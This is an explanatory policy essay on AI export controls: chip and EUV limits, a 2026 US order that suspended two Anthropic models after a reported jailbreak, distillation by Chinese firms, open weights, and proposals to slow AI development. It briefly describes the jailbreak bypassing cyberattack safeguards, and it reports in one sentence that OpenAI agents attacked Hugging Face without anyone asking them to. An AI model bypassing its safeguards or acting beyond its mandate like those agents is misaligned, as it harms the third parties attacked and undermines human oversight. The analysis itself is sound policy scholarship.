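Chinese firms would have less need to smuggle chips if they could make good ones in large numbers at home. The hardest step in doing so is EUV lithography. A lithography machine prints circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. ASML's EUV machines produce light of a very short wavelength by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so the machines guide it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

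In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who had worked out how to reproduce parts of the technology. Some of them used false names to keep the project secret. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government hoped for chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

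The export ban had kept ASML's machine out of China, but the people who understood it were free to leave the company. America's 2022 restriction on helping Chinese chip factories applied to Americans, and many of ASML's engineers are not American. Unlike the Soviet Union, which got a description of a bomb from Klaus Fuchs, the Shenzhen project hired people who had done the work. Sociologists of science would expect tacit knowledge to spread this way.

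The Chinese team still needs parts that are hard to get. According to Reuters, the project struggled to match the precision optics that ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, and it salvaged components from older machines. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. The Chinese team should need less time, because it knows the method works and has people who have seen it working. If it meets the 2030 date, China will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, and the export ban, which began in practice around 2019, will have held for a little over a decade.

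### How a hardware limit weakens

Limits on chips become less effective over time even without smuggling, because algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given result. Suppose training a certain model takes 20,000 H100s for three months, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. Training it in the same time would take about 6,670 chips after one year and about 740 after three. That is just under the 757 H100s that a data centre abroad may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

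Published estimates of this progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to Barnett. The table shows how many H100s the same three-month job would need at different rates.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6,667 | 2,222 | 741 |
| 10 times | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 60 times | 333 | 6 | Less than 1 |

The bottom row is best read as a warning about the estimates, because a rate measured over one period, on one kind of task, may not continue for three years. Few researchers would expect one GPU to do the work of 20,000 so soon. But even the slowest rate would halve the compute needed every seven or eight months. A government would have to keep lowering its chip limit to go on preventing a capability, and eventually it would be looking for clusters small enough to fit in an office. Barnett concludes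 that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

This problem is much smaller for nuclear material. Better designs somewhat reduced the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but by far less than threefold a year.

Limits on chips also restrict training more than use. Barnett points out that a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on a cluster of a few. Someone who obtains the weights therefore needs little hardware to run one copy, though running millions of copies still takes many chips.

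The decay matters less to a country that only wants to stay ahead. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both learn a method that triples what a chip can do, the American company still has ten times as much effective compute. The Chinese company will reach today's best results sooner, but by then the American company will have better ones.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers better?

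Critics think the controls have backfired. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage by making their methods more efficient. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model competitive with American ones at a much lower price. If the shortage led to these efficiency gains, the controls may have reduced the American lead they were meant to protect.

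Scarcity surely encouraged DeepSeek's engineers to economise, but DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Its success is better evidence of what a very good team could do with hardware that the first controls failed to stop than of what happens under an effective ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing resources.

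There is strong evidence that China is still short of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes for itself. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. One of its large data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

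Feith, who argues for strict controls, says that Huawei's latest chip lags the H100 from 2022. That would put it at least four years behind, though comparing single chips understates what Huawei can do by wiring many together. Some of this gap would exist without controls, but probably not most of it. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei claimed to have the world's most powerful AI processor. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC the next year.

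The controls on memory and machinery now seem to hold China back more than the controls on finished chips, which smuggling, rental and the H200 licences have all weakened. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A lack of memory or lithography machines limits a factory's output every year. Chinese firms also have the most reason to overcome these controls, and their success would be hard to undo, because a China that made its own EUV machines and memory would no longer depend on anything the United States could refuse to sell.

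None of this has slowed AI as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and nearly everyone outside the embargoed countries has been free to buy them. Because demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips that China would have bought, which reduces what the controls cost it. The burden falls more on countries that did not choose the policy. Chatham House complains that changes in US policy have made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries. Five countries with large data centre ambitions now need American permission for chips they could buy freely a week earlier.

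## AI models and methods: controls on what can be copied

Chip controls affect who can train an advanced AI model, but they have much less effect on models that already exist. Most leading American developers keep their weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet, so a customer in Canada can get answers from the model without receiving a copy. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In both cases, rivals can also learn from research papers, the developer's former employees and the model's answers. In June 2026, the US government took the new step of using export law to decide who could query two particular models.

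### Eighteen days in June

The models belonged to Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. In April 2026 it had introduced Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company at first gave it only to 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a limited group, and Fable 5, which had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, went to the general public.

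Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both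 models for everyone.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

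### A dangerous bypass or a trivial one?

Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak that gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of the more restricted model. Officials feared that hostile hackers would use it. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem. Another official claimed that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site.

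The government had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls.

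Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak very differently, as essentially a request for the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Before Fable's release, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had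 ever refused to fix anything.

The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak unlocked, and outsiders could not check because the government published no evidence at the time. Even if the officials were right, nationality was an odd thing to regulate, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve him. The government had no law for recalling a dangerous model, so it used an export-control law. The order became a recall only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

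### Is an answer from a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was broader than any before it.

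The letter rested on two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither would have been enough unless using a model over the internet also counted as exporting it.

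Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign spies. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

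Lawyers also questioned whether the department could control a model at all. In export law, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item. Even the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, not the model itself.

The weakest point was remote access, because the deemed-export rule covers only the release of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable reads its replies but never sees the weights or the source code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, a position that later complicated its rule on rented chips. In 2016 it added that the mere possibility of access to a technology did not count as a release.

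Harvard Law Review addresses the government's likely reply that giving access to a model is as good as releasing it, because a rival can train its own model on the first model's answers, a process called distillation. It counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because distillation already happens on a large scale, if Anthropic's own figures are right. But because distillation takes a great many questions, it might justify limits on volume or on particular customers, and hardly justifies forbidding a lawyer in Toronto from asking a single question.

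Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also raised free speech concerns because judges in the encryption cases had treated published code as protected expression.

A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), which represented Legion. The *Progressive* case and Ron Fouchier's dispute with the Dutch government also ended with the restriction gone and the legal question unanswered. A future commerce secretary could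 send another such letter, and its recipient would not know whether it was lawful.

### Did the order bring out rival models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that the order soon backfired. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. They write that all three announcements were responses to the order.

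That may be true of the announcements but not the products. Fugu has the clearest history. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, an announcement from April, already named Fugu Ultra, gave its test scores and invited people to try it. When Sakana AI put Fugu Ultra on general sale in June, it added a warning about what had happened to Anthropic's models. Fugu Ultra isn't an open-weight model either. It divides a task among models from several companies, including American ones, and combines the results. It can work without any one supplier, but it would be seriously impaired if the US government cut off all the American ones.

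Z.ai's case is more mixed. It gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). It would probably have published them without the order, since a model of that size takes more than a few days to train and Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5 in February. But the company clearly shaped its message around the order. In a statement of 13 June, included in a forum thread started by aloknnikhil, Z.ai's founder called the sudden restriction of certain models "deeply regrettable". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.ai timed the opening for 5:21, the minute at which Anthropic had received its letter. The order may have moved the launch by a few days, though there is no good evidence of that. Investors still liked the timing. Z.ai's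 shares rose by almost a third on the next trading day, as Caixin reported in *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026).

Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence about Rio beyond the timing. A city government could choose to publish a finished model two days after the order, but it could hardly have planned, adapted and tested one in that time.

Their broader complaint, that foreign customers learned from the order not to rely on American models, is more plausible. The loss of trust is real, though nobody has measured it. They also point out that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. But most of that rise must have come before June, and OpenRouter's figures leave out the many large customers who buy directly from American developers.

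### A file that nobody can recall

Lutnick could make Anthropic switch off Fable because Anthropic had the only copies. He could not have done the same with GLM-5.2 after 16 June. Its licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the weights, and the 1.51-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive. American export rules do not cover technology that its owner has published, and the Diffusion Rule would also have exempted published weights.

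Hardware still limits use somewhat. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 19 of them just to hold the full file. Compressed versions need fewer, usually with some loss of quality. A small company or a criminal gang could rent that many chips, so chip controls matter mainly for large-scale use.

People who download weights can also improve them far more cheaply than they could train a model from scratch. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying that all of the model's gains came from further training of the same base model. Others can do the same, and they can also remove safeguards. A developer that publishes weights can't stop them or even find out who they are.

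How long a dangerous ability stays in the hands of a few companies therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best secret ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. It also estimated that Chinese models, most of the leading ones open-weight, lag American models by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the seven-month figure in the autumn of 2026. The two figures differ partly because the American company Meta published some of the best open-weight models in earlier years.

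Both averages count from public release. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, since Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If a lag of seven to nine months held for Fable 5, anyone could download a comparable model between January and March 2027, and a control that lasts 18 days would cover very little of that lag. An average can't predict a particular case, and a model that is close on general tests may be well behind in hacking or ahead in something else.

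### Learning from the answers

A developer can learn from another company's model without having its weights, through a method called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often distill their own models to make small, cheap ones. American companies object when a rival distills their models through false accounts or against their terms of use.

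Anthropic has published the largest figures. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing about 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) from its models. It attributed roughly 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about coding tasks that the model carries out by itself over many steps, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges and said that Xiaomi had harvested customers' coding sessions. In February 2026 Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, and OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek.

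All of these claims come from the companies themselves. Only they can see their logs, and outsiders can't easily tell a distillation campaign from heavy ordinary use or from a rival testing its competitors' models. The companies also have a stake in these claims, because they compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic campaigns for stricter chip controls. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model learned, since a hundred thousand well-chosen exchanges may teach it more than ten million repetitive ones.

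To counter distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI both hide most of a model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and use software to spot suspicious patterns of requests, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 per cent. Nobody independent has confirmed either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences.

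ChinaTalk gives reasons to agree with Anthropic on that. Resellers in China offer access to its models through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' requests and the models' replies as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some subjects better than others. In coding, customers have to see the program the model writes and can test whether it works, so a rival can learn a good deal from the finished work alone. The accused companies mainly went after coding, which is also the skill that AI research and hacking depend on most.

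A developer could stop distillation completely only by no longer selling access to strangers. The June order did something close to this to Anthropic, although officials gave the jailbreak as their reason. Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 for 18 days, so nobody could distil it during that time. Its older models stayed on sale. The order therefore delayed distillers only briefly and partially, which matters because distillation probably gives Chinese developers some months of progress.

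### Papers that laboratories no longer write

AI companies used to publish most of their methods. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published an openly available paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design.

OpenAI broke with that habit in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, withholding the model's size, training data, hardware and training methods, and citing both competition and safety. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later adopted milder restrictions. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the laboratory was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic, and that staff had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher there doubted that the company would release the transformer paper today. The leading American laboratories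 still publish a lot about safety and about what their models can do, but much less about how they train their best ones.

These companies have voluntarily done something close to what Szilard asked of physicists in 1939, though mostly for commercial reasons. It is doubtful that this slows others much. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published both the weights and an account of how it had trained them. The gap was four months, compared with about six years for public-key encryption. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output, so the rediscovery may not have been fully independent. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that such a model was possible, which is often the most useful hint, just as physicists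 in Moscow knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

Secrecy works even less well when only some laboratories practice it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have continued to publish their methods in detail. ChinaTalk notes that ideas also spread through blog posts and parties in San Francisco. A laboratory that stops publishing can keep the details of its own work secret for a while, but its competitors can still read what others publish.

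### Researchers who change employers

Much of a laboratory's knowledge is tacit, such as which experiments failed, how to handle instability in a long training run, or how to judge a dataset. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change employers. Californian law makes nearly all agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and immediately start at Meta. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers for very large sums. Such moves spread knowledge quickly among American companies, even when the companies don't publish it.

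Some researchers move to China. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, put Wu Yonghui, a former senior researcher at Google, in charge of its basic AI research. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Both men had studied in China before working in the United States. An employer can sue a former employee who takes documents, and the government can prosecute, but neither can do much to stop researchers from taking their judgement and experience with them.

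Keeping foreigners out of American AI laboratories would seriously weaken those laboratories. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to figures from the research group MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. At leading laboratories, up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. Many of these engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules exempt, so Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in concluding that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers out of their own company's best models. But the June order did bar the rest of Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models for two weeks, until Lutnick exempted those staff for Mythos 5.

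### Theft and leaks

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once, without the effort of distillation. The closest public example is the leak of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on an internet forum. Meta tried to have copies taken down, but people all over the world already had them. Meta then chose to publish the weights of the next version.

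Thieves may also want to know how a company builds its systems. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He began in May 2022, and Google did not discover the copying until late 2023. It is unclear whether any Chinese company gained from the documents. A company that received them would still have had to design and manufacture the chips, and the controls on chipmaking would have made that harder, much as the shortage of plutonium delayed Soviet scientists who already had Fuchs's description of the bomb.

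Security is one of the few controls on ideas that do little harm to the rest of science, because it protects what a company already meant to keep secret. It is hard to maintain in a company that hires quickly and lets hundreds of people experiment with its models.

### What Beijing restricts

China has also worried about leaks. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that these travelers might give away secrets, or that the American government might have them detained as bargaining chips, as the officials believed it had done with a Huawei executive arrested in Canada in 2018. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

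China also restricts technology exports. Its Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added software that recommends content to individual users to the catalogue. This gave the Chinese government a say over whether the sale could include TikTok's recommendation software, its most valuable component. In January 2026 the ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, complied with Chinese export and investment rules. Manus had started in China, and its move to Singapore in 2025 did not prevent the review.

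These measures fit awkwardly with China's open-weight releases, but they still make some sense. DeepSeek could hold an engineer's passport while publishing the weights that the engineer helped to train. People can see what a model can do from its weights, but the engineer knows how to make the next one. Park's *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* suggests that in June 2026 the government was also considering limits on open releases. Such limits could slow foreign developers who build on Chinese models, including some American ones, but they would come too late to affect GLM-5.2.

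## If the United States slowed AI development alone

The US government designed its controls on chips and models to hold China back without slowing American companies. In September 2026, the heads of several of those companies proposed slowing their own development. If the United States did this without an agreement with China, the result would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. If they rely on it heavily, they would slow down too. Otherwise, they would overtake the Americans, and the technology would still be developed, but under China's government.

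### The case against going first

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that a country can regulate how its own people use AI, but that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". He writes that hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries are developing advanced AI with published methods and chips that anyone can buy.

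The United States also couldn't tell whether its rivals had slowed down too. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, but a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Koonin expects open societies to obey their own rules in ways anyone can check, and authoritarian governments to treat such rules as optional. The rules would then restrain only the more cautious side, which would lose military strength as well as business. He thinks the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war.

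Koonin adds that restraint would be hard to sustain at home. Most countries that chose to go without nuclear weapons had never had them, but a country that held back AI would be asking cancer doctors, farmers and programmers to wait for tools they already expected.

His argument is strongest for AI that already exists. He writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That is true for a modest model, but training a leading one takes tens of thousands of chips, and American companies own most of the world's supply. Few groups outside the United States could therefore take the lead soon, no matter how many can read the papers. His point about doctors and farmers is also a stronger objection to a permanent limit than to a delay of some months.

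The Trump administration shares his conclusion. The president rejected a slowdown in September on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had argued in July that the country could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". This reasoning treats each month of delay as a month of lead lost, which is right only if China would keep advancing at the same speed after the United States slowed down.

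### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started the September debate with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and partly because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

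Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without stopping training altogether. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

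Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Elon Musk also called for slower development. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. The Chinese government showed no sign of wanting to follow. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

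Amodei accepts much of the case against slowing down first. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to pair a slowdown with tighter limits on chips, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

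By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still asked for a slower pace, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic took two small steps on its own. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Six weeks is far less than any common estimate of the American lead over China, so Anthropic's delay hardly tests the objection.

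A longer slowdown would require someone to decide how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before accepting slower progress. None had a clear answer. She suspects that they are driven more by fear of China than by measurements of the lead, in which case no lead would be large enough.

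### Measuring the gap

Since 2023, American companies have built every model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A government planning a pause would need to know the gap when the pause began, which could differ from the average by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

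Some of this variation comes from the choice of test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, which reports his findings, says that Chinese developers may be unintentionally training for the published tests. GLM-5.2, launched shortly before the article appeared, matched a Western model only four months older, but the article says the real gap was probably larger.

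In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and points to an independent index on which the gap had stayed about the same. Still, eight months is close to Epoch AI's average, and China has not been ahead on any of these measures. Six to nine months is a fair summary of the American lead in 2026.

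### Drafting

People who worry that China will overtake a slower America often also complain that Chinese companies copy American models. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, points out that these views are in tension. If Chinese models improve mainly because American ones do, slowing the American ones might slow both, with no treaty needed. The post describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much followers' progress depends on the leader's.

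ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another, which racers call drafting. Drafting includes distillation, but followers gain in other ways too. They can use methods that someone else has paid to test, and buy training data for less a few months after the leaders did. Some may steal secrets. For other technologies, this spread from leader to follower is called diffusion.

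ChinaTalk starts with the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese AI, but takes its estimate of how much drafting helps Chinese laboratories from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, that advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's figure.

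The 6.5 months is the least certain of these figures. ChinaTalk says that the evidence behind it is scarce and that other estimates are similar but vary a good deal. The institute relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its own R1 model. In one DeepSeek experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. This is good evidence that a weak model can learn quickly from a strong one, but much weaker evidence about how many months a leading Chinese laboratory gains from Claude or ChatGPT, whose owners try to prevent such copying.

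The close match with the measured gap is not strong support either, because Chinese developers might be using their chips more efficiently than the institute assumes, and distillation would then explain less of the gap. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gives an estimate similar to the institute's. He thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

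Followers also benefit from knowing what is possible, as DeepSeek did after o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. A slowdown would give followers fewer new achievements to aim at, but they would keep what they have already learned from earlier ones.

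If the institute is right, China would probably take longer than six or seven months to catch up after a complete American halt. Chinese laboratories might need up to about 13 months to reach the level where the Americans stopped through compute alone, assuming their chips and methods improved as fast as the Americans' have. They would get there sooner if they could keep copying the models already on sale. Sacks's rule that a month of delay loses a month of lead is therefore too pessimistic, though probably only by months.

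The United States began to test China's dependence in late 2026, when it restricted China's access to rented chips and American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai had allegedly delayed new models for lack of chips, and that the gap for Chinese models, then three to six months, might grow to as much as nine. If it does, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing American models' answers to train on. An American slowdown would slow China only if China depended on those answers or on other discoveries by American companies.

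### Limiting compute or delaying releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States could slow AI development. In one, the government or the companies limit the inputs to research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. In the other, companies develop models as fast as before but hold them back longer for safety tests.

Limiting compute would shorten the American lead by less than one might expect, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, having 16 times as much compute gives a lead of 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their expected lead from compute would fall from 13 months to about ten.

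Rules that only require more testing would reduce the American lead by much less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific rules that safety campaigners want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that meant losing 2 per cent of American compute, the lead would shrink by about three days.

Deeper cuts are riskier. Giving up three-quarters of American compute would reduce the expected lead to 6.5 months. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months for China, the lead would disappear. If it instead recovered half of any lead, the Americans would still be about three months ahead. The second assumption is more plausible, because a follower has less to learn from a leader who is only slightly better. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That conclusion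 applies to a single cut. A limit that kept American compute from growing while China's grew would shrink the lead further every month.

Delaying releases would protect the American lead better. Suppose drafting, or learning from released American models, saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies wait six months longer than they do now to release each new model. Chinese developers would then learn from models six months older, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change, or might even grow. American companies would lose sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all the customers would switch to Chinese companies.

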